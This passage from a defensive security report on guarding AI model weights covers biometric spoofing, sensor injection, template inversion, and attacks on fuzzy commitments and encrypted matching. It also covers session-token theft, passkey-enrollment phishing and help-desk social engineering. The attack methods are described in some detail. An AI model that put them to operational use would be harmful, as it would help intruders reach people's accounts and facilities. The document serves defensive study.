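Under NIST's rules, a system that meets the fake-detection target may allow an attacker ten failed tries before delays begin and 100 in all, twice as many as a system that misses the target.

As with an ordinary stranger, though, the tries may not be independent. A 7 percent rate could also mean that 7 percent of copies always work and the rest never do. In that case, if 100 attackers each brought a different copy, only seven would get in, however often they tried. If the tries were independent, about 52 would get in within ten tries. The true number is probably between the two, but it can't be calculated from an IAPAR alone.

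To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1 percent over ten independent tries, a system would need an IAPAR of about 0.1 percent. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 attacks without a success, 20 times as many as iBeta made with each kind of fake. It would be much cheaper for the company to allow fewer tries and send a guard whenever the reader detects a fake, instead of treating it as an ordinary failed login.

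### Why new fakes get through

Most detectors learn from examples. A detector trained on printed irises may learn to recognize the marks of a particular printer, which will not help it detect a contact lens.

The 2025 fingerprint contest included fakes made by a newer method that uses fingerprints left on phone screens. JIIOV's detector missed about 7 percent of the conventional fakes and 46 to 49 percent of the newer ones, depending on the scanner.

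In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained five general-purpose image models to detect fake irises, leaving out one category of fake each time to test whether the models could still detect it. When the missing category was textured contact lenses, which have a printed iris pattern, the models typically had an error rate near 50 percent, no better than guessing. Adjusting them to miss only 5 percent of the lenses often made them reject more than 84 percent of genuine users. But on one collection of pictures from an unfamiliar source, with familiar kinds of fakes, the best error rate was below 2 percent.

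Anand and colleagues think the models' general training is part of the reason. A model that has to recognize a cat in any light learns to ignore small differences in texture and lighting, which often reveal a fake. Generated irises were also difficult. The error rate on one collection was typically above 47 percent, even though the training data included generated irises from another source. These models were not commercial iris products, which may do better.

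A detector can miss familiar kinds of fakes when the lighting differs from that in its training. One detector that Ma and colleagues tested accepted 7.5 percent of fakes when its training had covered all six kinds of lighting in the test. In a separate test with two kinds of lighting absent from its training, it accepted 26.3 percent, including 36 percent of the copies shown on screens. It also rejected slightly fewer genuine palms, 7.7 percent instead of 9.3 percent. A company that installed such a reader in a corridor with unfamiliar lighting would therefore get no extra complaints from employees to warn it of the problem.

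Detection of particular fakes has improved. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020) reports that the best entry missed 59 percent of attacks across five types. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog's software was 99.99 percent accurate in detecting modern textured lenses in that year's contest. The organizers still found morphed irises challenging, along with a payment scenario with printouts, e-book readers and doll eyes. The two contests used different fakes, so their results do not measure overall improvement.

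### Forged data behind the sensor

An attacker who can reach the cable between an iris camera and the computer that checks its images can record the data sent when a researcher logs in, then send it again later. Even an excellent detector of fake eyes will find natural reflections and signs of a living eye in the recording, so improving the detector will not solve this problem.

The attacker can also digitally alter images of an eye. An earlier gaze-tracking check reliably detected people wearing a printed iris on an eye patch, because the patch did not move like an eye. *Swap It Like Its Hot* (2024) instead placed the victim's iris pattern over images of another person's eye. The eye movements remained natural, so the altered images could fool a check that relies on movement. The attacker needs the victim's iris pattern but no special equipment.

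An attacker may be able to get the palm data he needs from the reader itself. *EMPalm* (2025) reconstructed images of palm lines and veins from the electromagnetic signals that palm readers give off. It tested seven prototypes and three commercial devices, and the reconstructed images deceived advanced recognition models. This shows that a person's palm pattern can leak without anyone photographing the hand, but not that a complete commercial reader with fake detection would accept the images.

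One defense is sensor authentication, in which the system accepts data only from a camera that has proved its identity with a cryptographic key. When a central computer makes the comparison, NIST requires both sensor authentication and a protected connection between the camera and the computer. It recommends making the comparison on the user's device where possible, because a successful attack on a central system could affect many more people.

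With signed capture, the camera signs each picture together with a random number the system has just sent. An old recording fails because its number is out of date, and an altered picture fails because the signature no longer matches. The company can also require attestation, in which the camera sends a signed report of its make, software and state that may reveal tampering.

A valid signature shows which camera took the picture, but not whether a real eye was in front of it. If the attacker holds a printed iris up to a genuine camera, the camera will sign the picture of the printout. The company therefore needs fake detection as well as signed capture. It also has to protect the signing key, because anyone who steals it can sign forged pictures.

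To test these defenses under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, evaluators try to inject forged data and check whether the system detects it. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* notes that the company Identomat has earned High-level certification for its iPhone software. That certificate does not cover a camera wired to a laboratory door, so a buyer should ask for a test of the actual product. The same article reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for assessing services against NIST's new requirements, including those on injection.

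### Coercion and collusion

If someone threatens the researcher until she opens the door, the camera photographs a real eye that matches her template, and no data are forged. The FIDO Alliance notes that methods for detecting fakes cannot be used to infer a person's intent. A company can give employees a duress code, a second PIN that opens the door as usual but silently calls for help, though this works only if the employee dares to use it.

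A colluding employee can open the door for a stranger, and one who manages enrollment can store the stranger's iris under a colleague's name. Temoshok and colleagues say that their guidelines do not protect against people who willingly share their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect such sharing. A two-person rule helps more than a better camera because the attacker must also recruit or threaten a second employee.

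### A guard at the door

A human guard at the door would stop most of the cruder fakes. A guard should notice a wax hand, a sheet of paper or a phone held up to the camera, and can step in after two failed tries. An attacker using the copied iris that works 7 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of getting in with two tries, compared with 52 percent with ten. A guard can also check that the person at the camera is the one on the badge. Staff can supervise enrollment too, which BioSec said was not done in the wax hand demonstration.

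Textured contact lenses are harder to notice because they sit in a real, moving eye. An injection attack may not look suspicious, because the attacker looks into the camera like any other employee while the system receives a researcher's picture through the cable. Attackers can also bribe guards or talk them into making exceptions, and a coerced employee may look calm.

The guard also cannot help when someone uses the researcher's account from somewhere else. At home, an attacker can try out fakes in private and controls the laptop and its camera. A company that relies on its guards should therefore not accept the same biometric check for remote access to its model weights. It could instead let employees open the weights only from the guarded room.

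## Storing biometric data, and what happens when they are stolen

An attacker who wants to copy the researcher's iris can photograph her or break into the database where her company keeps its templates.

If the company stores passwords properly, a thief who breaks in gets only their hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string, always the same one for the same input, and a good one is impractical to reverse. The login system hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. This doesn't work for an eye or a finger, because two readings of the same one are rarely identical and a single changed bit produces a completely different hash. Juels and Wattenberg explain in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (2013, first published in 1999) that biometric systems therefore usually store templates in readable form.

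A company can also replace a stolen password within minutes. Juels and Wattenberg point out that a person who logs in with a fingerprint can replace it at most nine times, by switching to another finger. The researcher, who uses an iris, can replace it only once, by switching to the other eye.

Biometrics aren't secret even before a theft, since irises can be photographed and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. Stealing a database mainly lets a thief get thousands of people's biometrics at once, often labeled with their names and jobs, without having to follow anyone with a camera.

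### OPM and BioStar 2

In 2015 intruders stole the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held background-check files for security clearances. According to Krebs on Security (2016), they had copied background files in the summer of 2014 and 4.2 million personnel records that December, and began taking fingerprints on March 26, 2015. OPM (2015) at first counted 1.1 million people's fingerprints, then found more in archived records. In its statement, OPM referred to "fingerprint data" without saying whether these were images or templates.

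OPM said that federal experts considered the potential for misuse limited "as of now", but that this could change with technology. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) covered a House committee's majority staff report, which said that because of poor logging, the country would never know with certainty which documents the intruders took. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers were believed to be based in China and that officials feared lasting damage to counterintelligence. For example, a stolen fingerprint could expose an intelligence officer traveling under a false name, without anyone having to make a fake finger. The committee faulted OPM for lacking strong multifactor authentication and called for zero trust, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

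BioStar 2 is closer to the researcher's situation because it controls doors. Employers use this web-based system, made by the South Korean company Suprema, to admit staff by fingerprint or face. On August 5, 2019, researchers from vpnMentor, a website that reviews VPNs, found they could read much of its database through a browser. *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) describes 27.8 million records, including over a million fingerprint records, pictures of users, security clearances and unencrypted passwords. Suprema closed off access on August 13.

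vpnMentor said the database contained people's actual fingerprints, but Suprema said it contained only templates, from which nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint or face. Ingersoll (2019), in *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*, reported that Belgium's regulator had said the exposed data included fingerprints and identifying images of 2,000 employees of the staffing company Adecco. Suprema also said it had no indication that anyone had downloaded the data, and Verdict reported no evidence that malicious hackers had obtained them.

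The greater danger may have been that an intruder could change the records. According to vpnMentor, he could have replaced an employee's stored fingerprint with his own and altered the activity logs. The door would have opened to his real finger, so even perfect detection of fake fingerprints would not have stopped him.

### From a template back to a picture

Suprema's defense depends on templates being irreversible. Specialists once believed that the usual fingerprint template, a list of the points where ridges end or fork (minutiae), was irreversible. Wijewardena, Grosz and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprint Template Invertibility*, trained a neural network to reconstruct a fingerprint image from such a list. Commercial software then matched nearly all of the reconstructions to the right finger. Templates made by a neural network were harder to reverse, but the network that made them still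 accepted most of the reconstructed prints as matches.

Attackers can also reconstruct faces from stolen face templates. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, assumed that the attacker could run many photographs through the software that made the stolen templates, and trained their system on the results. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested their system on templates from software it had not seen in training. Earlier methods had succeeded on such templates about 0.1 percent of the time, no more often than a random stranger would.

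| Stolen template | Rebuilt image matches the original picture | Rebuilt image matches another picture of the same person | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint minutiae, checked by commercial software | About 100% | 98.3% | 0.01% |
| Fingerprint template from a neural network, checked by the same network | 86% | 68% | 0.01% |
| The same, checked by commercial software | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0.01% |
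| Face, template software available to the attacker | 99.9% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Face, template software not seen in training | 25–37% | 15–17% | 0.1% |

The 95.1 percent figure is for a fairly easy collection of photographs. It fell to 33 percent on a collection with large differences in age, lighting and pose.

Iris templates are vulnerable too. Wijewardena and colleagues describe earlier work that rebuilt iris images from three kinds of template. Templates made with wave-shaped filters, the approach Daugman uses, were easier to reverse than those made with neural networks.

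In these experiments, the rebuilt images went directly to the matching software. At a real door, the thief would still have to make a fake that fools the sensor or bypass the sensor and inject the image. None of the experiments used Suprema's own templates, but the results are a good reason not to trust a vendor's claim that a template is harmless.

### A database, a card or a device

A central database is the most convenient place to store biometric templates. A researcher enrolls once and can use every door, and the company can identify her without a badge. But one theft exposes everyone's templates, and an intruder who can write to the database can enroll himself.

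If each employee carries her own template on a smart card, a thief has to steal 500 cards to get 500 templates. The company can sign the template on each card so that a thief can't replace it with his own. But an employee who forgets her card can't get in.

Her template can also stay on her phone or laptop, which then does the comparison. After the BioStar 2 exposure, the FIDO Alliance pointed out that its standards keep biometric data on the device and never on a central server (Perala, 2019, *Security Researchers Allege Vulnerability in Popular Biometric Access Control System*). With this arrangement, the company has to trust the device's report that the comparison succeeded.

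Temoshok and colleagues also favor local comparison. An agency that compares biometrics centrally must authenticate the sensor, secure the connection, and protect the data with safeguards such as encryption and access controls. It may also restrict a stored template to particular sensors or models.

NIST's rules also allow the system to use the new picture taken at each login to update the template as the person's body changes or, with their explicit consent, for research. The system must then erase the picture immediately, which prevents an archive of usable images from building up.

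### Fuzzy commitment on ten bits

vpnMentor advised Suprema to store an irreversible hash of each fingerprint. An ordinary hash would reject nearly every genuine user, but Juels and Wattenberg found a way to make hashing tolerate small differences.

The method borrows from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message damaged in transmission. In a small example, a valid codeword has two blocks of five bits, and each block is all zeros or all ones. The system repairs a damaged block by majority vote, so it can correct up to two wrong bits per block.

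At enrollment, the system reads the template *w* and picks a random codeword *c*. It stores a hash of *c* and the offset *w* XOR *c*, which has a 0 wherever the two strings agree and a 1 wherever they differ. It then discards both *w* and *c*. At login, it XORs a new reading with the offset and corrects errors in the result.

| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Template *w* | 01010 | 10101 |
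| Random codeword *c* | 00000 | 11111 |
| Stored offset, *w* XOR *c* | 01010 | 01010 |
| New reading, one wrong bit per block | 11010 | 11101 |
| New reading XOR offset | 10000 | 10111 |
| After the majority vote | 00000 | 11111 |

The last row is *c*, so its hash matches the stored one and the user gets in. If a stranger's reading is 10110 00011, the same steps give 11100 01001, which the vote turns into 11111 00000. Its hash differs from the stored one, so the system refuses him.

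A thief could break this example by trying all four codewords. Once he finds *c*, he can combine it with the offset to get the template. Juels and Wattenberg therefore recommend about 2^80 codewords, so that a thief would need an average of 2^79 guesses. They describe a code of nearly that size that corrects 85 errors in 511 bits, or about 17 percent.

That 17 percent limit would reject some genuine users whom an ordinary iris system accepts, because two pictures of the same eye differed in up to 33 percent of their bits in Daugman's tests. A code that corrected more errors would have fewer codewords, so the right one would be easier to guess.

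The security proof also assumes that every possible template is equally likely, which is far from true of real templates. Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, opened 289 of 300 protected accounts by trying the faces of 5,449 strangers instead of guessing codewords.

The system had a false accept rate of 0.1 percent. With 5,449 independent tries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^5,449, or over 99 percent, so the result is about what the formula predicts. The login limits that protect a live system would not stop a thief with the stored data, because he can test faces on his own computer. Even with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, he would have a 42 percent chance per account using the same 5,449 pictures.

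Keller and colleagues then recovered the templates and rebuilt the faces. Amazon's commercial face recognition service matched 64.8 percent of the rebuilt faces to the original photograph and 44.6 percent to a different photograph of the same person. *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme* reports recovering keys from several iris systems with little effort, by exploiting the common practice of correcting errors in separate chunks.

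### Replaceable templates and encrypted comparison

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) lists three requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. A thief should not be able to recover the biometric trait from a protected template or link one person's templates across databases, and the company should be able to replace a stolen template.

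A revocable transform is meant to let a system replace a stolen template. The system scrambles each template using a secret or a set of parameters specific to the user, and compares only the scrambled versions. After a theft, it chooses new parameters and enrolls the user again with the same eye.

The scrambling has to preserve enough detail for recognition, which a thief can also use. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems (2025)* describes a transform in which raising one setting improved recognition but also made the original template easier to recover. Face recognition was always more accurate without the protection. A thief who collects several scrambled versions of one template has more equations from which to calculate the original.

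Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted data, so a server can compare an encrypted reading with an encrypted template without decrypting either. The sensor holds the key. According to Rahimi and colleagues, this reduces accuracy very little. But the computation has been slow, and early systems returned only a similarity score. Faster methods later let systems make the yes-or-no decision under encryption too.

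Even a yes or no reveals something. Rahimi and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit made-up templates to the system. He first tries faces until one matches, which takes 1/FMR attempts on average. Starting from that match, he changes the template in a random direction and repeatedly halves the distance between an accepted version and a rejected one, until he finds the boundary. All boundary points are equally far from the stored template, so with enough of them he can calculate where it lies. For a template of *d* numbers and *P* halvings per direction, the expected number of attempts is:

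1/FMR + *P* × (*d* + 1)

Recovering a template of 512 numbers takes about 20,000 attempts, with 20 halvings per number and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Faces rebuilt from the recovered templates passed more than 98 percent of the time.

NIST's limit on consecutive failures should stop an attacker from searching for a first match. It may be less effective against one who already has a photograph that works, because many of his later attempts will succeed and could reset the count. Sensor authentication is a better defense because it prevents him from submitting made-up templates.

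A company may also have trouble finding a product that protects templates in any of these ways. Temoshok and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the availability of such schemes was limited. For most companies, keeping templates out of a central database is more practical.

### What an employer owes its staff

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand and face. Before collecting any of these, an employer must tell the employee in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner. Employees can sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But the law allows an employer to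 make the release a condition of employment, so it does not guarantee an alternative for employees who refuse.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. It also prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. Consent is not freely given if an employee could lose her job by refusing, so an employer that relies on it has to offer another way in, such as a badge and PIN, without penalizing those who choose it. Some employers may be able to rely on national employment law instead.

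Shen, Gan and Xia note that China's rules, in force since June 2025, generally prohibit storing raw face images without separate consent and direct organizations to use extracted features instead. Their results show that storing features protects people less than it seems to.

The alternative offered to employees who refuse biometric scans can become a weak point. If a badge and PIN open the same laboratory as a badge and an iris scan, an attacker can avoid the scan by stealing the badge and PIN of someone who opted out. The company could have a guard check those employees in person, which would respect their choice without giving the attacker an easier route.

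## Connecting the biometric check to the access decision

If the researcher's phone compares her finger with the template, the policy decision point receives only a message that the comparison succeeded. An attacker who can forge that message doesn't need her finger or a copy of it. Modern login systems therefore keep a cryptographic key in the device, use the biometric check to unlock the key, and sign the message with it.

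### Why a biometric needs a physical key

Temoshok and colleagues do not accept a biometric trait as an authenticator on its own. The user must also prove that she has a physical authenticator, such as a security key, a smart card or a phone that holds a secret key. Her fingerprint can unlock the key inside the device, so that a single device verifies both something she has and something she is. Alternatively, a central computer can compare her iris while she presents a separate device. NIST prefers the first method.

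NIST's reasons are the weaknesses of biometrics: copies can deceive the system, matches are uncertain, the traits are not secret, stolen templates are hard to replace, and storing them raises privacy concerns. A cryptographic key largely makes up for the first four, because it is secret, checking it gives a definite yes or no, and the company can cancel it the same day.

The rule helps most against distant attackers, who could collect pictures of 500 employees' faces from the internet but not their security keys. The biometric check or PIN protects a lost key. NIST allows at most ten wrong PINs in a row, so a thief who finds the researcher's key has a 0.1 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 0.001 percent chance of guessing a six-digit one.

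A face match also does not show that the user meant to log in. A phone's camera may capture her face while she is reading the news. In these cases, NIST requires a deliberate action as well, such as pressing a button.

### A passkey login, step by step

Passkeys follow a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical rules for the web. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is a draft of the fourth version. The third version became a formal standard on August 25, 2026.

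The researcher first registers her phone with the company's site, say weights.example.com. The phone creates a pair of keys for that site. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and sends the server the public key, which can only check them. A later login goes like this:

1. She opens the site, and the server sends a challenge, a fresh random number. W3C's sample code uses 32 bytes.
2. Her browser passes the challenge to the phone's authenticator, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to that site.
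3. The authenticator asks for her finger, face or PIN and checks it locally.
4. If the check succeeds, the private key signs a message that covers the challenge, the site's address and a flag indicating that the authenticator verified its user.
5. The server verifies the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own and that the flag is set.
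6. The policy engine considers this result together with the other evidence, such as her role and the state of her laptop. If it approves, the server starts a session.

RSA, one of the three signature types in W3C's sample code, works with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. The phone calculates 4^7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The server calculates 16^3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the challenge or the address, the hash changes and the old signature is no longer valid.

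Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. It is the number that can be multiplied by 3 and then divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, to leave a remainder of 1. Real RSA keys typically use a number with more than 600 digits, which is far harder to factor, and real signatures also add padding.

The address in the signed message protects her from phishing. If an attacker lures her to weights-example.net, which passes on the real site's challenge, her phone has no key for that address and so can't sign, even if she is completely fooled. A six-digit code offers no such protection because she can type it into the fake page, which forwards it to the real one. Temoshok and colleagues therefore never count a login with a hand-typed code as phishing-resistant.

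Attestation normally happens at registration rather than at every login. A manufacturer can give its authenticators an attestation key, which signs each new public key along with information about the device's make and capabilities. The company can use this information to reject models it has not approved. NIST also allows attestations to cover the accuracy of the biometric sensor and the health of the laptop. But an attestation made at registration cannot reveal malware that arrived later, so the policy engine still needs current reports from the device-monitoring system.

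### What the signature does not reveal

A valid signature shows that a key registered to the researcher's account signed this challenge for this site, and that the authenticator reported a successful user check. It does not show whose finger was on the sensor, and W3C warns that the check gives the server no "concrete identification of the user". If she has enrolled her husband's finger on the phone, he can also produce a valid signature. So can anyone who knows her PIN, because the authenticator sets the same flag for a PIN as for a fingerprint.

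A company that needs to know the researcher herself is present therefore can't rely on an ordinary passkey alone. It could issue devices, supervise fingerprint enrollment on them, and turn off the PIN, but employees whose fingerprints the sensor can't read would need another way to get access.

In a simple networked door reader, the iris camera compares the researcher's eye with her template and sends "match, employee 214" to the controller that operates the lock.

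| | Passkey on a phone | Simple networked iris reader |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives at the decision point | A signature on a fresh challenge | A match result and an employee number |
| Whose trait it was | Unknown; anyone enrolled on the phone | The employee whose template matched, barring a false match or a fake |
| What a thief finds in the central database | Public keys | Templates, if the company stores them there |
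| What an attacker gains by taking over one device | The ability to log in as its owner | The ability to report a match for any employee |

The reader gives the company better evidence of who is at the door, but only if its message is genuine. As with camera images, a signature and a fresh number stop an attacker from injecting an old message, but the controller still relies on one reader's key to identify every employee. A better design would also put a private key in each badge and have the badge sign the controller's challenge, so that an attacker who took over the reader would still need the researcher's badge.

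### Stolen sessions

After the researcher logs in, her browser keeps a session token, often in a small file called a cookie. The system accepts this token in place of a new login, as with the forum tokens in the OpenAI break-in, so anyone who copies an ordinary token can continue her session without her key, finger or PIN.

The security company Huntress tracked an attacker who used stolen Microsoft 365 sessions to get into email accounts at 79 organizations between July 14 and September 22, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026), some victims landed on fake pages that relayed Microsoft's real login page and second-factor prompt. When they logged in, the relay kept the token that Microsoft issued. In one case the attacker was using the session four minutes after the victim reached the second-factor prompt.

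A passkey should defeat that kind of relay, but it can't protect a token on an infected computer. SC Media's *Infostealer malware compromises Claude accounts, bypassing 2FA* reports that Anthropic confirmed the theft of active Claude sessions from Windows and Mac computers. The malware got attackers past both two-factor login and single sign-on, which lets one login open many services. The thieves wanted paid usage on customers' accounts rather than access to Anthropic's own systems, but the same method would work against an employee.

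Session time limits reduce the damage. At NIST's middle level of assurance, a session should last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity. At the strictest level, the limit is 12 hours, and the recommended limit without activity is 15 minutes. None of these limits would have stopped an attacker who started within four minutes and stayed active.

A stronger defense is to tie the session to the device. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Google's version, which became available in Chrome on Windows that April. With this protection, as Temoshok and colleagues explain, the browser proves it holds a secret instead of sending it, so a copied cookie should be of little use on another computer. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that the feature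 was on by default for users of its Workspace office software in Chrome on Windows. Google says only that the feature reduces the risk. Malware that remains on the researcher's laptop may still be able to act through her open browser.

The policy engine can also refuse a token used from an unlikely location. Over four days in September, the attacker in the Huntress case used one IP address to get into accounts at nearly 30 organizations. Access policies at four organizations, which may include some of those 30, blocked that address 1,052 times. This is one of the few public cases with figures for a check on the circumstances of a login as well as the credential, but it doesn't show how the organizations differed in other ways.

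Programs also hold tokens, and they connect without a biometric check. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that in August 2025 hackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the maker of an AI chatbot for company websites, to take large amounts of data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a customer database service. Even a perfect login system for those companies' employees would not have prevented the data theft.

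### Attackers who enroll their own keys

A stolen session eventually ends, so an intruder has reason to add his own login method. At 19 of the organizations in the Huntress case, the attacker removed the victim's second factors and registered a new one within three hours of getting in. In one account he activated an authenticator app labeled "iPhone 13". Changing the password does not remove such an app, and every later login that uses it looks like a proper two-factor login by the victim.

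Passkeys are open to the same trick. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (2026), by Houssem Eddine Bordjiba of the login company Okta, describes a campaign that began in April 2026. A caller tells an employee that she must register a new passkey and directs her to a fake Microsoft page. She enters her password, then either types in a code from a text message or an app or approves a prompt on her phone. The caller or an accomplice uses these to log in to her real account. The fake page then displays a meaningless "recovery key" for her to copy out, probably to keep her busy while the attacker registers his own passkey.

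Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts, so the last step is an inference from the phishing kit's code. The inference is plausible because intruders in a similar campaign enrolled their own devices, according to *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

NIST requires that users be notified whenever an authenticator is added to their account. In the campaign Okta describes, that notice would reassure the victim, since she believes she has just registered a passkey. Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) reports that in the campaign Mandiant investigated, the intruders sometimes turned on an add-on in the victim's mailbox and used it to delete the email about the new login method. Such deletions are a good argument for NIST's rule that login services must support at least two notification addresses.

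Blocking the enrollment of an unauthorized key is better than reporting it afterward. Before a new key is added, NIST requires a login at the highest assurance level the account supports, or at the level the new key will have, whichever is lower. The company should require a fresh signature from an existing key during enrollment, because otherwise a stolen session might be enough to add a new one. It can also accept new keys only from laptops it manages.

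### Resets, fallbacks and new hires

When employees lose their keys, someone has to restore their access. In September 2023, attackers reportedly found an employee of the casino company MGM Resorts on LinkedIn, called the company's help desk and got it to restore access. The attack that followed disrupted hotels and casinos and cost over $100 million, according to *Máte MFA a myslíte si, že je hotovo?*, a sponsored article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

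When a caller may be impersonating an employee, Mandiant advises help desks to hold a live video call in which the caller shows a government ID next to their face, and to get approval from the employee's known manager. For a password reset, staff should call the employee back on a number already on file. They should not accept an employee number or a manager's name as proof, because the attackers have such details from earlier thefts. Since software can now imitate a face on video, a company guarding model weights would do better to require a visit in person.

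Biometrics suit this situation, in which the employee no longer has her key. If staff verified her identity in person at NIST's highest level when she joined, the system must compare her with the biometric sample they took that day before restoring an account at the strictest login level. For other accounts, NIST accepts two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code and a remaining authenticator, or a repeat of the original identity check.

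Attackers can also use a weaker login method that the company left switched on. According to Lupa.cz, an external worker for Uber received repeated login prompts on his phone in September 2022 and rejected them for about an hour. Then someone posing as Uber's IT staff told him on WhatsApp that the prompts would stop if he approved one, and he did. A passkey would have done little to protect his account if it still accepted those prompts.

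Some of the tokens in the Huntress case came instead from device-code login, which is meant for equipment without a convenient keyboard. The attacker starts a login on his own machine and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine page. Because the page's address is correct, even a passkey can approve the attacker's device. A company that doesn't need this kind of login should turn it off.

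None of these controls helps if the company hires an impostor. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* covers an August 2025 warning from Anthropic that North Korean operatives had used Claude to fraudulently obtain remote jobs at US technology companies. An impostor hired this way gets a genuine account, and his passkey correctly identifies him as the person the company hired. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails a new worker a security key that is already set up. This is convenient, but the key goes to whoever supplied the address. For jobs with access to sensitive systems, the company could check documents and hand over the key in person.

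### OpenAI's hardware key requirement

OpenAI has dealt with several of these gaps for some outside users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted security researchers and organizations more capable and permissive models for defensive work. An intruder who took over a member's account could use those models for attacks.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 30, 2026) announced a setting that turns off passwords and requires passkeys or security keys. It also ends recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins. Users who turn it on can recover an account only with a backup passkey, security key or recovery key. OpenAI's support staff cannot recover it for them, which removes the help desk as a target but means someone who loses every key may lose the account.

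The announcement said that individual members would need this setting from June 1. From September 1, 2026, they also had to use a hardware-backed passkey, the FIDO Alliance reports. Yubico (2026), which sells the keys to OpenAI's users, confirmed that the rule took effect that day. Members who do not comply return to standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Under the April terms, organizations could instead attest that their own single sign-on was phishing-resistant.

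A hardware-backed passkey keeps its private key on one device, so a thief normally has to take the device itself. Many ordinary passkeys sync through a cloud account so that they work on a user's phone, tablet and laptop, and an attacker who takes over that account may be able to copy them. NIST therefore bars synced passkeys from its strictest authentication level.

The rule does not stop a member from lending their key, and malware could still steal a session, though the session would be shorter. The rule covers only access to models through OpenAI's service, not to the models' weights.

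### If the signatures fail

A passkey login is only as secure as its signature scheme. If an attacker could calculate private keys from public ones, he could log in as a researcher without her phone or fingerprint. A stolen list of public keys, normally almost worthless, would give him access to the accounts they belong to. He could just as easily forge attestations and signed camera images that used the same scheme.

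On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, which OpenAI published, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error will not remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

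The statement does not identify any algorithms or methods, so it does not show whether passkeys are at risk. W3C's sample code accepts RSA and two schemes based on elliptic curves, none of them post-quantum. A company that uses these has no public evidence that its logins are broken, but it can't rule out a problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat". OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

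A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. No production systems were affected, and HAWK was a candidate rather than a finished standard, but a company that moves to a post-quantum scheme should still make sure it can change schemes again.

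A company can protect its logins by replacing its signature scheme before anyone can exploit it, because an old login is useless to an attacker once its challenge has expired. Encrypted files are at greater risk because an attacker can store them today and decrypt them years later.

Replacing the signature scheme means giving every employee a new passkey and replacing any security keys that cannot make the new signatures. Callers like those in the Okta case could use the change as a convincing excuse to phone employees about registering a passkey. The company can reduce this risk by having each employee approve the new key with their old one while the old signatures are still secure, or by handing out the new keys in person.

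## Access controls around model weights

The researcher now has a passkey, a company-managed laptop and an iris template for the laboratory door. If she passes all three checks, what she can do next depends on where the company keeps the model weights and what software it puts between her and the file. RAND's 2024 study lists measures for each of its five security levels, and two documents from 2026 give more detail on the third and fifth.

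### RAND's measures, level by level

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks, which estimate the minimum a system at each level would need, and lets security teams adapt them.

| Level | Access to the weights | Login and devices | Building | CISA zero trust stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees; a log of which account had access and when | Usually a password plus a text message or authentication app | Mostly the guarded data centers of ordinary cloud providers | Traditional |
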